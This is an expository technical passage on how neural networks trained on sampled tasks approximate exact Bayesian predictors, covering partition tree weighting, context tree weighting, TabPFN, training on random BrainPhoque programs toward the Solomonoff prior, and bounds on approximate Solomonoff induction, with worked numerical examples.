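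One algorithm is partition tree weighting (PTW), which Veness and colleagues published in 2013. Under its prior, a fair coin toss decides whether the sequence has a switch exactly in the middle. If it doesn't, the whole sequence is one segment. If it does, the same procedure applies to each half, and so on down to single symbols. Half of the sequences drawn from this prior therefore have no switch. A sequence of 256 symbols has four switches on average, and the prior allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways to divide it.

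PTW avoids listing them by working on blocks. Let KT(x) be the probability that the KT estimator, the exact predictor for a single coin with this prior, gives to a whole block x. The probability of the block under PTW is

P(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ P(left half of x) P(right half of x),

and a single symbol has probability ½. The first term covers the case without a switch, and the second covers all divisions with a switch in the middle.

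The KT estimator gives the block 0011 a probability of 0.0234, which is low because the symbols look as if they came from two different coins. The half 00 has a KT probability of 0.375, so P(00) = ½ × 0.375 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3125, and P(11) is the same. Hence P(0011) = ½ × 0.0234 + ½ × 0.3125² = 0.0605. The second term contributes 0.0488, so the four symbols raise the probability of a switch in the middle from 0.5 to 0.81.

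PTW computes the probability of the next symbol by dividing the probability of the sequence including that symbol by the probability of the sequence so far. A new symbol affects only the blocks that contain it, one at each level, so a sequence of 256 symbols needs nine updates per step.

### LIN and the results for switching sources

Willems published the other algorithm, LIN, in 1996. Its prior allows a switch after any symbol. If the current segment has lasted ℓ symbols, it ends there with probability 1/(2ℓ). This probability falls from 1/2 after one symbol to 1/20 after ten, so a long segment is likely to continue.

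LIN keeps one hypothesis for each position at which the current segment could have started. At each step it does the following:

1. Predict the next symbol with the KT estimator under each hypothesis, using only the symbols since that starting position, and average the predictions by weight.
2. When the symbol arrives, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
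3. Move a share 1/(2ℓ) of each weight to a new hypothesis, in which a segment starts at the next symbol.

After the symbols 01, this gives three hypotheses:

| Current segment starts at | Weight | Probability of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| symbol 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| symbol 2 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| symbol 3 | 0.417 | 0.500 |

The weighted average is 0.583. A single KT estimator would give 0.5, because it has counted one 0 and one 1. LIN gives a higher probability because the 0 may belong to an earlier segment. Each symbol adds one hypothesis, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length, which is far less than averaging over all 2^(n−1) divisions one by one would require.

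Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack, and transformers. A stack is a memory that gives access only to its top item. A transformer uses the stored history at each step instead of passing on a memory state. The transformers had 16 layers, and the recurrent networks had 256 units followed by two further layers. Genewein and colleagues trained each type ten times from different starting weights and measured its average regret on 10,000 new sequences.

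On data from the LIN prior, every type of network matched the LIN algorithm almost exactly in every run. On data from the PTW prior, the best run of each type came close to the optimum, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error. Typical runs varied more between architectures, so success on this data depended partly on the starting weights. When every segment had the same fixed length, the networks learned where the switches fall and did about as well as a KT estimator that restarts its counts at each true switch.

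The LSTM trained on PTW data matched PTW, with almost the same average regret at each position in the sequence. Fast adaptation alone does not explain this match. LIN also adapts quickly, but it has a higher regret than PTW on PTW data because its prior puts the likely switches in different places. The LSTM had therefore learned specifically that switches are most likely at the halfway point, the quarter points and so on.

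Genewein and colleagues also drew segment lengths uniformly between 1 and 256, a prior for which they had no exact algorithm. Networks trained on these sequences had lower regret than LIN. Amortised prediction is most useful when there is no exact algorithm, but then nobody can tell how much of the remaining regret is avoidable.

### Context tree weighting

In the switching experiments, the probabilities change with time. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested sources whose probabilities depend on the most recent symbols. In a Markov source of order k, these probabilities depend only on the last k symbols. In a variable-order Markov source, the number of recent symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. For example, the next symbol might come from coin A if the last symbol is 0, coin B if the last two are 11, and coin C if they are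 01. These rules form a tree with one coin at the end of each branch.

To generate a source, Grau-Moya and colleagues start with one coin for all contexts. With probability ½ they keep it. Otherwise they split the contexts by their last symbol and repeat the procedure on each group, looking one symbol further back each time, up to 24 symbols. They draw each coin's bias from the Beta(½,½) distribution. A source has 13 coins on average, but half of all sources have only one.

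The exact predictor for this prior is context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. Let s be a context, meaning a particular run of recent symbols, and let x_s be all the symbols that came immediately after s in the sequence. Then

P(x_s) = ½ KT(x_s) + ½ P(x_0s) P(x_1s),

where 0s and 1s are the context s extended by one earlier symbol. The formula has the same form as the one for PTW, except that it divides the symbols by what preceded them instead of when they occurred. At the maximum depth, P(x_s) is simply KT(x_s). The probability of the whole sequence is the value for the empty context. A new symbol changes one value at each depth, so the algorithm needs at most 25 updates per step.

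For instance, take the sequence 01010101 with a maximum depth of one, and assume a 0 before the start. If all eight symbols are treated as flips of one coin, their KT probability is 0.00107. Splitting them by the previous symbol gives 01111 after zeros and 000 after ones, with KT probabilities of 0.0273 and 0.3125. The product is 0.00854, eight times the one-coin probability, so the probability that the previous symbol matters rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

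Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five architectures in three sizes. The small transformer had two layers and represented each position with 16 numbers; the large one had six layers and used 256 numbers per position. The recurrent networks ranged from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 128. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences of length 256, or 64 million sequences in total. The researchers trained each design three times and tested the resulting networks on 6,000 new sequences.

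Regret fell with size for every architecture. The large transformer matched CTW, and the large LSTM came close. Plain recurrent networks and recurrent networks that could read from and write to a tape did worst. The tape adds memory, so Grau-Moya and colleagues think that training probably failed to find weights that use it.

Average regret is a weak test of long-range memory because most of the sampled trees are shallow. Grau-Moya and colleagues broke the results down by depth and context length and found that the smaller models predicted well only for shallow trees or very short contexts. They warn that contexts of 11 or more symbols were too rare for reliable figures. CTW is exact only for sources with a limited context, which excludes many computable sources. The researchers also trained networks on the outputs of random programs to get closer to Solomonoff's predictor.

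### Prior-fitted networks and TabPFN

The method is also used in practice. Müller and colleagues' networks for predicting from whole datasets are called prior-fitted networks. TabPFN, by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, applies the method to tables in which each row is a case and one column holds the value to predict. The user gives the trained network the rows with known answers and the new rows, and it returns predictions for the new rows without changing its weights. Versions appeared in 2023 and 2025, and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes TabPFN as the state of the art for prediction on small real-world tables.

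To test whether TabPFN is close to an exact Bayesian mixture, researchers have checked for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictors have whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. Good predictions on real tables aren't enough to show this closeness, because TabPFN's errors also depend on how well the artificial prior suits the table. Under the martingale property, the probability a predictor gives a 1 now equals the average probability it expects to give after one more observation. For example, after seven ones in ten flips, the KT estimator gives a 1 a probability of 0.682. This becomes 0.708 if the next flip is a 1 and 0.625 if it is a 0. The average of these two values, weighted by the current probabilities of a 1 and a 0 (0.682 and 0.318), is again 0.682.

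According to Aswadi and colleagues, Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN lacks this property. It therefore can't be the exact posterior predictive for any mixture of sources that draw rows independently. Aswadi and colleagues also report that Ng and colleagues tested a weaker condition, which allows deviations that vanish as data accumulate. TabPFN violated this condition too, yet uncertainty intervals built from its predictions contained the true value about as often as they should. Its uncertainty estimates can thus be useful even though its predictions are not exactly Bayesian. Fortini and colleagues tested another relaxed condition, but their results were inconclusive because the test needs too much computation.

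### Recovering the prior from a trained transformer

Aswadi and colleagues ask which prior a trained transformer has absorbed. They call a transformer Bayes-filtered if its training sequences come from tasks drawn from a prior, as in the training loop above. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, requires only that the network generate symbols. For coins, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty prompt and draw the first flip from the network's predicted probabilities.
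2. Add the flip to the input, draw the next one, and continue for several hundred flips.
3. Record the share of ones.
4. Repeat this many times. The distribution of the recorded shares approximates the network's prior over biases.

If the process starts from a prompt of real flips instead, the distribution approximates the network's posterior. De Finetti's theorem justifies this. If the order of the symbols in an infinite sequence does not affect its probability, the sequence behaves like flips of a coin whose bias was drawn once at the start, and the long-run share of ones equals that bias.

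Aswadi and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. They generated 1,000 sequences from an empty prompt and recovered a distribution of biases close to the uniform prior. With a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered distribution was close to the exact posterior, Beta(6,28), which has a mean of 0.18.

Generating long sequences can reveal differences between predictors that ordinary comparisons of predictions miss. Suppose that one predictor is certain that a coin is fair, while another gives equal probability to a coin that always lands 1 and a coin that always lands 0. Both give the next flip a probability of 0.5. They disagree only after seeing that flip, when the second becomes certain that every later flip will match it.

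Aswadi and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks, M. They used three families of task: urns with balls of twelve colours, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains with ten states. For each M, they drew M tasks from a broad prior and kept them fixed, but generated new sequences from them at every step. The exact target is the Bayesian mixture of those M tasks, called the memorising solution. The alternative, called the generalising solution, uses the broad prior instead.

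The memorising and generalising solutions can differ widely. If the only training coins have biases of 0.5 and 0.9, then after two ones in ten flips the memorising solution assigns a probability of 0.50 to another 1, because the flips almost rule out the 0.9 coin. The generalising solution, with a uniform prior over all biases, assigns 0.25.

With few tasks, the networks behaved as the theory predicts. For M = 8 in regression and urns, and M = 4 in Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the M training tasks. On prompts from those tasks, the recovered posterior matched that of the memorising solution, though less clearly for Markov chains. As M grew, the posterior shifted from the memorising solution towards the generalising one. Raventós and colleagues had reported this shift in 2023 by comparing predictions. For urns with prompts of 16 balls, Aswadi and colleagues found it in the posterior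 but not in the predictions.

With intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first approached the generalising solution and later moved towards the memorising one. Carroll and colleagues saw the same pattern in regression in 2025. A network can therefore behave like a Bayesian with the wrong prior. The memorising solution has the lower log-loss throughout, so the minimum alone doesn't explain the shift at large M or the early generalisation. Both also depend on how training approaches the minimum and on what the network can represent.

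Aswadi and colleagues report one random seed for their training runs, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies with the starting weights. With many tasks, the two priors become so similar that the recovered prior hardly distinguishes them. Aswadi and colleagues also assume, but did not verify, that the network's generated sequences have the order-independence that de Finetti's theorem requires, or the corresponding property for Markov chains. Where the recovered distribution matches a known exact answer, the match supports the result. On regression prompts from new tasks, however, it matched neither solution, so they can't tell whether the network's posterior is unusual or the method has failed.

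### Outputs and internal computation

A network whose outputs match those of the exact algorithm computes nearly the same function on the histories tested, but possibly by a different method. For example, the PTW probability of 0011 is 0.0605 whether one uses the recursion or adds up all five possible divisions directly, so comparing outputs can't distinguish these two methods.

A 16-layer transformer can't consider 2 × 10⁴⁵ divisions of a sequence one at a time, so a network that matches PTW on long sequences must use some shortcut. It could be PTW's recursion, another exact method or an approximation whose errors are too rare to affect the average regret. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that their transformer implements a Bayesian mixture over trees, as CTW does. The overlap between its predictions and CTW's supports that claim, but it isn't evidence that the transformer computes the mixture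 the way CTW does.

Evidence about how a network makes its predictions has to come from inside the network. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Shai and colleagues trained transformers in 2024 on sequences from hidden Markov models. They fitted a linear function from the transformer's internal activations to the exact posterior over the hidden state, and found that the activations represent this posterior. This goes beyond matching the next-symbol probabilities, because different posteriors can give the same ones.

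However, the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues show that a state can contain a quantity that the network doesn't use. A stronger test would be to change the part of the activations that represents the posterior and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Mikulik and colleagues came closest to this when they put translated states into their LSTMs, but the match was incomplete in that direction.

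## Reaching for the universal limit with random programs

A network trained on coin flips learns to approximate Bayesian prediction well only for coins. After a hundred flips that strictly alternate between 0 and 1, the exact predictor for coins of unknown bias still gives a 1 a probability of one half, because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s. Context tree weighting soon learns the alternation, but it fails on a sequence with 1s at square-numbered positions and 0s elsewhere, because the gaps between the 1s eventually exceed the number of recent symbols it uses. A wider task distribution removes some of these failures. If the tasks are all programs, with shorter programs more common, the Bayesian mixture is the Solomonoff prior M. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues worked out how to generate such training data and trained networks on it.

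### Why M can be sampled but not computed

A universal machine fed with coin flips outputs a training sequence drawn from M. Each program serves as a task in the training loop. By the law of large numbers, the share of outputs that begin with x approaches M(x) as the number of samples grows.

Counting samples does not make M computable, because an observer can't always tell when an output is complete. A program that has printed 0110 may run for a billion steps before it prints a fifth symbol.

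*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is incomputable. If a program could compute M for binary sequences, another program could use it to print a sequence z by choosing at each step a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first t symbols of z a probability of at most 2^−t. But z is the output of a program of some fixed length ℓ, so M must give every beginning of z a probability of at least about 2^−ℓ, which contradicts the first bound when t is large.

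The same construction works against a trained network, since a network is also a program. It yields a sequence on which the network's loss is at least one bit per symbol forever, while M's total loss never exceeds roughly the length of the program that prints the sequence. So no network is close to M on every computable sequence. However, the program that prints this sequence has to contain the network's weights. A million 16-bit weights could take 16 million bits, and coin flips would produce such a program with probability about 2^−16,000,000, so the sequence has practically no effect on the average training loss.

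### The bounded Solomonoff prior

Grau-Moya and colleagues identify three infinities that prevent anyone from using M directly. There are infinitely many programs, a program may run forever, and its output may be infinitely long. They put a limit on each: programs have at most L bits, the machine stops after s steps, and outputs have at most n symbols. The result is the bounded Solomonoff prior,

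M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over the programs p of at most L bits whose output after s steps begins with x,

for strings x of up to n symbols, and zero for longer strings. Sampling from it takes a finite time, because the machine always stops.

For example, in the programming language used in the experiment, a four-instruction program prints the symbol 1 forever, taking about three steps per symbol. With a limit of 30 steps, this program adds to the probability of ten ones in a row, but not eleven.

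Raising any of the limits can only add programs to the sum, so M_{s,L,n}(x) rises towards M(x) as all three grow. Leike and Hutter call M's next-symbol probabilities "limit computable", because a program can produce estimates that converge to them, although nobody can tell when the estimates are close enough.

If the limits stay fixed during training, the network's target is the bounded prior. To make M the target, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the limits grow, so that each new sample comes from a longer run of a potentially longer program. The frequencies in the data then converge to M, and so does a network that always matches them. This convergence again requires realisability and successful training, which they call unrealistic assumptions.

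### Outputs that stop early

Many programs print a few symbols and then nothing more. Suppose 1,000 training outputs begin with x, and 500 of them continue with a 1, 400 with a 0, and 100 stop. The estimated probabilities under M are then 0.5 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 0, and the missing 0.1 is the probability that no symbol follows. M is therefore a semimeasure, whereas a neural network's output probabilities always add up to one.

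Solomonoff's normalisation closes the gap by dividing each probability by the sum over all possible next symbols:

M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / Σ_b M(xb).

In the example, this gives 0.556 for a 1 and 0.444 for a 0. Dividing a probability by a number no greater than one never lowers it, so M_norm gives every sequence at least as much probability as M does. Its log-loss is therefore never higher than M's, and the bounds for M also hold for M_norm.

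A small change to the training loss makes M_norm the target. Transformers usually train on sequences of one fixed length, so Grau-Moya and colleagues pad each short output with arbitrary symbols and leave them out of the loss. The choice of symbols therefore has no effect, and only the 900 outputs that continue past x contribute to the loss at the next position. Of these, a fraction 0.556 continue with a 1, so predicting a 1 with probability 0.556 gives the lowest loss.

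They also considered adding a special end symbol to the alphabet. The network would then learn M itself, giving the end symbol a probability of 0.1 in the example. But an output may have stopped only because the machine reached its step limit, and the program might have printed more with more time. Training the network to predict an end in such cases would move it away from M.

Another option is to discard every output shorter than n and train on the rest, but the probability of a short string would then depend on n. As n grows, only the programs that print forever remain, and Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines no program can compute the resulting prior, even in the limit.

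### Other distributions over programs

Coin flips mostly produce programs with dull outputs. It would be more efficient to draw promising programs more often, but the resulting mixture might then no longer be universal. Theorem 9 of Grau-Moya and colleagues gives conditions under which it still is. Let Q(q) be the probability that the input to a universal machine U begins with the bits q. The conditions are:

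1. Some program computes Q, and Q is a proper probability measure, so that Q(q0) and Q(q1) add up to Q(q).
2. Q(q) is greater than zero for every finite string q.
3. Along any infinite input, the probability of the first n bits approaches zero as n grows.

For a suitable Q, such as a biased coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9, the distribution of U's outputs is exactly the Solomonoff prior of another universal machine V.

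The proof uses arithmetic coding in reverse. V reads fair coin flips, decodes them into bits distributed according to Q, and runs U on the decoded bits. Its outputs therefore have the same distribution as U's outputs on input from Q. To show that V is universal, the proof constructs a program for U that turns its remaining input back into the original fair flips and passes them to an ordinary universal machine. This conversion depends on the program's own code, so the proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own description.

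The second condition ensures that Q excludes no program. The third ensures that the input never runs out of randomness, which V needs to imitate random sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues show with an example that the first condition also matters. If Q(q) is 4^−length(q), every string has positive probability, but Q(q0) and Q(q1) add up to only half of Q(q). On flips of a fair coin, the normal Solomonoff prior converges to the correct probability of 1/2. With this Q, the probability given to the symbol that comes next almost surely falls below 1/3 infinitely often.

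Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, had already proved a similar result. If Q is computable and gives no single infinite input positive probability, then running all suitable universal machines on inputs drawn from Q produces the same set of priors as running them on fair coin flips. His condition on zero probabilities is weaker, because Q may exclude some strings as long as it gives positive probability to the codes that determine which other machine the universal machine simulates.

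Writers on Solomonoff induction often present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, because fair coin flips make short programs more probable than long ones. They also link it to the principle of indifference, because programs of equal length are equally probable. Sterkenburg regards both features as artefacts of one definition, since the same set of priors can be defined without a fair coin. This weakens both justifications to the extent that they depend on the coin. He also rejects Hutter's argument that the weights 2^−K are optimal because they are at least a constant fraction of any other admissible weights. Every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, so it doesn't favour any particular mixture.

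### What universality leaves open

Replacing fair flips with Q amounts to replacing the machine U with V, so the constant in the regret bound can change by any amount. If a program q makes U simulate the true source, the mixture's regret is at most log₂ 1/Q(q). For a program of 1,000 bits, half of them zeros, this bound is 1,000 bits with a fair coin and about 1,740 bits with a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. With a coin that lands 0 with probability one in a million, it is almost 10,000 bits. Theorem 9 applies equally to all three coins.

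The regret bound also requires a machine that can imitate any other using a fixed number of extra bits, so training data that could in principle contain any sequence is not enough. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) separates the ability to produce any sequence from the stronger senses of "universal" with the example of a machine that copies its input. When fed coin flips, this machine can print every possible sequence, but the corresponding predictor gives each symbol probability 1/2 forever, even after a million zeros.

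### Training on BrainPhoque programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues built a language called BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainf\*ck, one of the smallest languages that can express any program. BrainPhoque has a row of memory cells, all zero at the start, and a pointer to one of them. Seven basic instructions move the pointer left or right, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the current number. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 16, so there are 17 possible output symbols, and the numbers wrap around at either end of that range. They used 200 cells, stopped each program after 1,000 steps and cut its output at 256 symbols.

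The program mentioned earlier that prints 1 forever consists of "raise", "open loop", "print" and "close loop". The loop repeats as long as the current cell isn't zero. If all seven instructions are equally likely, about one random program in 2,400 starts with these four.

The main change from Brainf\*ck is that the computer generates the program at random while running it. Whenever it reaches the end of the code so far, it adds a random instruction and executes it. If the current cell is zero when a loop opens, the computer skips the loop body and generates it only if execution later returns there. The computer also ignores surplus closing brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program.

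This experiment used the same five types of network, the same sizes and the same length of training as the Markov experiment. Each network was therefore trained on the outputs of at most 64 million random programs, out of about 10^845 possible strings of 1,000 instructions.

Most random programs print very regular sequences, such as one symbol repeated or a short cycle. Only about 0.02 per cent produce more interesting patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore collected these programs and fitted a simple model to them, in which the probability of each instruction depends on the two before it. The fitted model raised the share of interesting outputs to 2.5 per cent, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. It nearly doubled the average probability of "print", from 0.14 to 0.27, and almost never produced pairs that cancel out, such as "raise" followed by "lower". The mixture remains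 universal by Theorem 9, provided that no instruction has probability zero in any context.

The results in the January 2024 preprint do not include this improvement, because the networks trained on the original, uniformly drawn programs. With one non-regular output per 5,000 programs, a test set of 6,000 would contain only one or two. The average scores therefore mainly measure how quickly a network recognises a simple repetition.

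### Results on program outputs

Larger networks had lower regret, and Grau-Moya and colleagues describe all of the networks as fairly accurate. A finished program prints its output with certainty, so the regret here is the network's log-loss. Regret increased with the length of the program that generated the sequence. This agrees with the theory, but many other adaptive predictors would show the same pattern, since longer programs tend to print more complicated sequences.

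On outputs of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256. Their regret was often ten times that of the other networks, and the LSTMs performed best. M's predictions normally improve as a sequence gets longer, but the failure doesn't contradict the training argument, because the bounded prior defines no target beyond the maximum output length.

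In the Markov experiment, the researchers could compare the networks with the exact mixture. Here the mixture is infeasible to calculate, because even the bounded prior is a sum over an astronomical number of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on its loss. If a program of ℓ instructions printed the sequence, M gives the sequence a probability of at least 7^−ℓ, so its loss is at most ℓ log₂ 7, or about 2.81ℓ bits. Before counting instructions, they removed surplus brackets, pairs of instructions that cancel out, and everything first executed after the last symbol was printed, which often shortened the program by a third.

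All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this non-trivial because the bound uses the program that generated the sequence, while the networks receive only its output. But they also call the bound loose, so a network can beat it and still be far from M.

The bound is loose for two reasons. The shortened program may still be much longer than the shortest one with the same output, and M also includes every other program that prints the same sequence. For example, suppose that a random program repeats "move right, raise" 25 times and then enters the loop that prints the current cell. It prints 256 ones, just like the four-instruction program. None of its 53 instructions cancel out, so the shortening procedure removes nothing. The losses on this output are:

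| Predictor or bound | Loss on 256 ones (bits) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 17 symbols | 1,046 |
| Upper bound from the 53-instruction program | 149 |
| KT estimator extended to 17 symbols | 51 |
| M | at most 11 |

The KT estimator only counts how often each symbol has occurred, yet its loss is almost 100 bits below the upper bound, though still at least 40 bits above M's. Random programs often have such detours, so a predictor far simpler than M can have a loss below the bound on this kind of data.

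By the KL argument, no predictor can have a lower expected loss on these data than the exact mixture. A network's average loss therefore lies between that of the mixture and the upper bound, but we don't know how wide this range is or where in it the network falls. Grau-Moya and colleagues expect that a much tighter bound would take far more computation.

The length of the sequences also limits how much universality can matter here. Giving all 17 symbols equal probability costs 1,046 bits on 256 symbols. If the shortest program for a source has more than about 373 instructions, the upper bound on loss from its prior weight is higher than that, so the bound does not guarantee that even M predicts better than random guessing.

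### Transfer to other tasks

A universal predictor should also do well on computable sources that did not generate its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore tested the networks trained on random programs, without further training, on 15 algorithmic tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they require. Checking whether a string contains an even number of b's requires only a fixed number of memory states. Reversing a string requires a stack, and multiplying binary numbers requires a tape. Each test sequence is a series of inputs and correct outputs, and the networks are scored only on their predictions of the outputs.

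The transformers transferred best, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the gain as "a small increase in accuracy". They measure it against a predictor that gives all symbols equal probability, which a network can beat without learning the task. In the even-number task, the answer is always one of two symbols. A network that only learned which two symbols appear as answers would be right about half the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a random choice among 17.

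For the test on variable-order Markov sources, they retrained LSTMs and transformers on BrainPhoque programs with a two-symbol alphabet. The LSTMs transferred best, again in comparison with random guessing. Half of these sources are a single coin, for which counting the ones and zeros is optimal, so a network can beat random guessing on average by doing little more than counting. Both tests show that networks learn something reusable from random programs. A stricter test of universality would compare each network with one trained directly on the target tasks, or with a simple adaptive predictor such as the KT estimator.

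### Later work on program-generated data

Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs may give little probability to the tasks people care about, whereas human text already reflects those tasks. They propose learning a better distribution over programs, which Theorem 9 permits, and mixing the resulting data with existing datasets.

Young describes what this kind of learning would achieve with unlimited computing power. Ordinary Solomonoff induction starts every sequence with the same prior, so it has no counterpart to training on a dataset of separate sequences. Young's version assigns weights to all universal machines and updates them after each sequence. He proves that any such mixture is again the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. The total excess error over the dataset is bounded by the complexity of the source that generated it, measured relative to the initial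 weights over machines, so the average excess per sequence approaches zero as the dataset grows. A poor initial choice of machine adds a large constant to the bound, but only once for the whole dataset rather than once for every sequence. Like M, this ideal predictor is incomputable.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) makes the search for better programs part of training. A generator produces programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque, and a learner trains only on their byte outputs. Every string of instructions runs without errors and stops after a limited output. The programs can also read a tape of random bits, so a single program can represent a random source such as a biased coin. The BrainPhoque programs had no such input, so any randomness in their output had to come from newly drawn instructions.

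*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) tests whether training on random data helps a network before it has seen any real examples. A transformer trained on randomly generated data with computational structure predicted six simple datasets without further training. It did better than chance on all six, needing fewer than 8 bits per character. It also beat a Markov model on some of them, and larger networks did better than smaller ones.

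As in the earlier transfer tests, chance is a low standard. A predictor that gives equal probability to 64 characters and ignores the other 192 needs only 6 bits per character on text written in those 64. The Markov model is a harder baseline because it uses the preceding characters, and the transformer beat it only in some cases. These results are evidence that the transformer learned prediction methods that carry over to new data, but they do not measure how much natural data such pretraining could replace. Measuring that would require training two identical networks on the same text, one of them pretrained on random programs, and comparing how much text each needs to reach the same loss.

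## What an approximate minimiser still guarantees

By the KL argument, the Bayesian mixture ξ has the lowest expected log-loss of any predictor, but a trained network π only comes close to that minimum. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the best networks trained on coins with hidden switches came within roughly 0.01 nats of the exact algorithm's regret over 256 symbols. A gap this small is negligible on average, but Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that it can still allow very poor predictions on rare tasks.

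Li and Teng assume that the amortisation gap KL(ξ‖π) is at most η bits over the whole sequence. Averaged over the task distribution, π then loses at most η bits more than ξ. On a single task with prior weight w, the extra loss can be about η/w bits, which is large if the task is rare. The paper is a preprint, and Li and Teng say that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

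### The bound for a single task

On a task μ with weight w, the expected regret of ξ is at most log₂ 1/w bits. For any π with a gap of at most η, Li and Teng prove that

KL(μ‖π) ≤ e/(e − 1) · (log₂ 1/w + η/w),

where e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. Multiplying the right-hand side by ln 2 gives a bound on the total squared error, the quantity in Solomonoff's convergence theorem.

Suppose η is 0.01 bits and w is 2^−20, so that about one training sequence in a million comes from this task. The ideal predictor's regret is at most 20 bits. For the approximate predictor, η/w is 10,486 bits and the whole bound is about 16,600 bits. A predictor that gives every symbol probability 1/2 has a total log-loss of only 256 bits on a binary sequence of 256 symbols, so the bound is uninformative for sequences of that length.

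The bound is weak because rare tasks hardly affect the training loss. If the network's loss were 10,000 bits higher on every sequence from this task, its average loss over all tasks would rise by less than 0.01 bits.

For Solomonoff's predictor, w is about 2^−K(μ), and the bound on the squared error is K(μ) + η2^K(μ), up to a constant factor. To keep the second term below one bit, the gap η must be below 2^−K(μ), so each additional bit of complexity halves the permitted gap. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the gap must be below about 10^−301 bits. Part of the convergence theorem still holds. If the gap stays finite over an infinite sequence, the total squared error on every task is also finite, so the predictions still converge to the true probabilities, though this may take an extremely long time.

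### The rare-prefix construction

A better proof could not remove the term η/w, because some predictors really do perform that badly. Li and Teng construct one for binary sequences as follows:

1. Choose a task μ that always prints the same sequence z, and a beginning y of z that is improbable under the mixture. Let q be ξ(y).
2. Copy all of ξ's predictions, except for the N predictions along z that follow y. Replace each of those with probability 1/2 for both symbols.
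3. Add up the cost. Each altered prediction follows a history with probability at most q under ξ and costs at most one bit when that history occurs, so the gap is at most Nq. Setting N to η/q, rounded down, keeps it within η.
4. Run the new predictor on μ. Since μ always prints y, the predictor makes all N altered predictions. Each adds one bit to the log-loss and 1/2 to the squared error.

If q is close to w, the damage on μ is therefore about η/w bits.

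For example, suppose there are 2^20 equally weighted tasks, each of which outputs its own 20-bit code and then 236 zeros. The exact mixture loses 20 bits on the code and nothing afterwards, because the code identifies the task. If a predictor matches the mixture except that it guesses at random after one particular code, its loss on that task rises from 20 bits to 256, the same as guessing throughout. Its average loss rises by only 236/2^20, or about 0.0002 bits. A gap of 0.01 bits in average loss is therefore enough for a predictor to fail in this way on 44 tasks.

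To show that the bound is tight for the universal mixture, Li and Teng need sources that begin with a string y whose probability is about as small as the source's prior weight. Their sources produce m ones, a zero, m patternless bits, and then zeros forever, and y is everything before the endless zeros. The number of ones gives the length of the patternless part, so no such y is the start of another. They use this to prove that ξ(y) is at most a constant times 2^−K(μ). Infinitely many sources therefore have a possible error of order η2^K(μ). A patternless string followed only by zeros would give a slightly weaker result, because the shortest program for such a source may also have to specify where the string ends.

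The construction places the errors by hand, so it is no evidence that gradient descent would put them there. A network with evenly spread errors would lose only about η extra on each task. But the two networks can have the same expected log-loss, and an ordinary test would rarely reveal the difference. A test set of 10,000 sequences, the number used in the switching experiments, has only about a 1 per cent chance of including any sequence from a task with weight 2^−20.

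### The average over tasks

On one task ν, the extra loss of π over ξ is the average of log₂ ξ(x)/π(x) over sequences from ν. Averaging this over tasks with the prior weights is the same as averaging over sequences from ξ, which gives KL(ξ‖π). Hence

Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖π) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + KL(ξ‖π).

The average cost of using π instead of ξ is exactly the gap, with no factor of 1/w.

The squared error splits in the same way, because ξ's prediction is the posterior average of the tasks' predictions. If a coin is equally likely to have bias 0.5 or 0.9, ξ gives the first flip a 0.7 probability of landing 1. The average squared distance from 0.7 to the two biases is 0.04. For a network that predicts 0.75, the average is 0.0425. The difference is 0.05², the squared distance between the network's prediction and ξ's. Li and Teng show that the total average excess in squared error is at most η ln 2.

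This doesn't work for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose that a sequence consists entirely of 1s with probability 3/4 and entirely of 0s otherwise. Li and Teng calculate that the average Hellinger error on the first symbol is lowest when the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.9, whereas the mixture predicts 0.75. Moving slightly from 0.75 towards 0.5 raises the average error by an amount proportional to √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

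The identity for log-loss also gives a quick check on the single-task bound. Put μ in one group, with weight w, and combine all other tasks into a second source with weight 1 − w. The regret of ξ is at most log₂ 1/w on the first and log₂ 1/(1 − w) on the second. Since the regret of π on the second source can't be negative, the identity implies

w KL(μ‖π) ≤ w log₂ 1/w + (1 − w) log₂ 1/(1 − w) + η.

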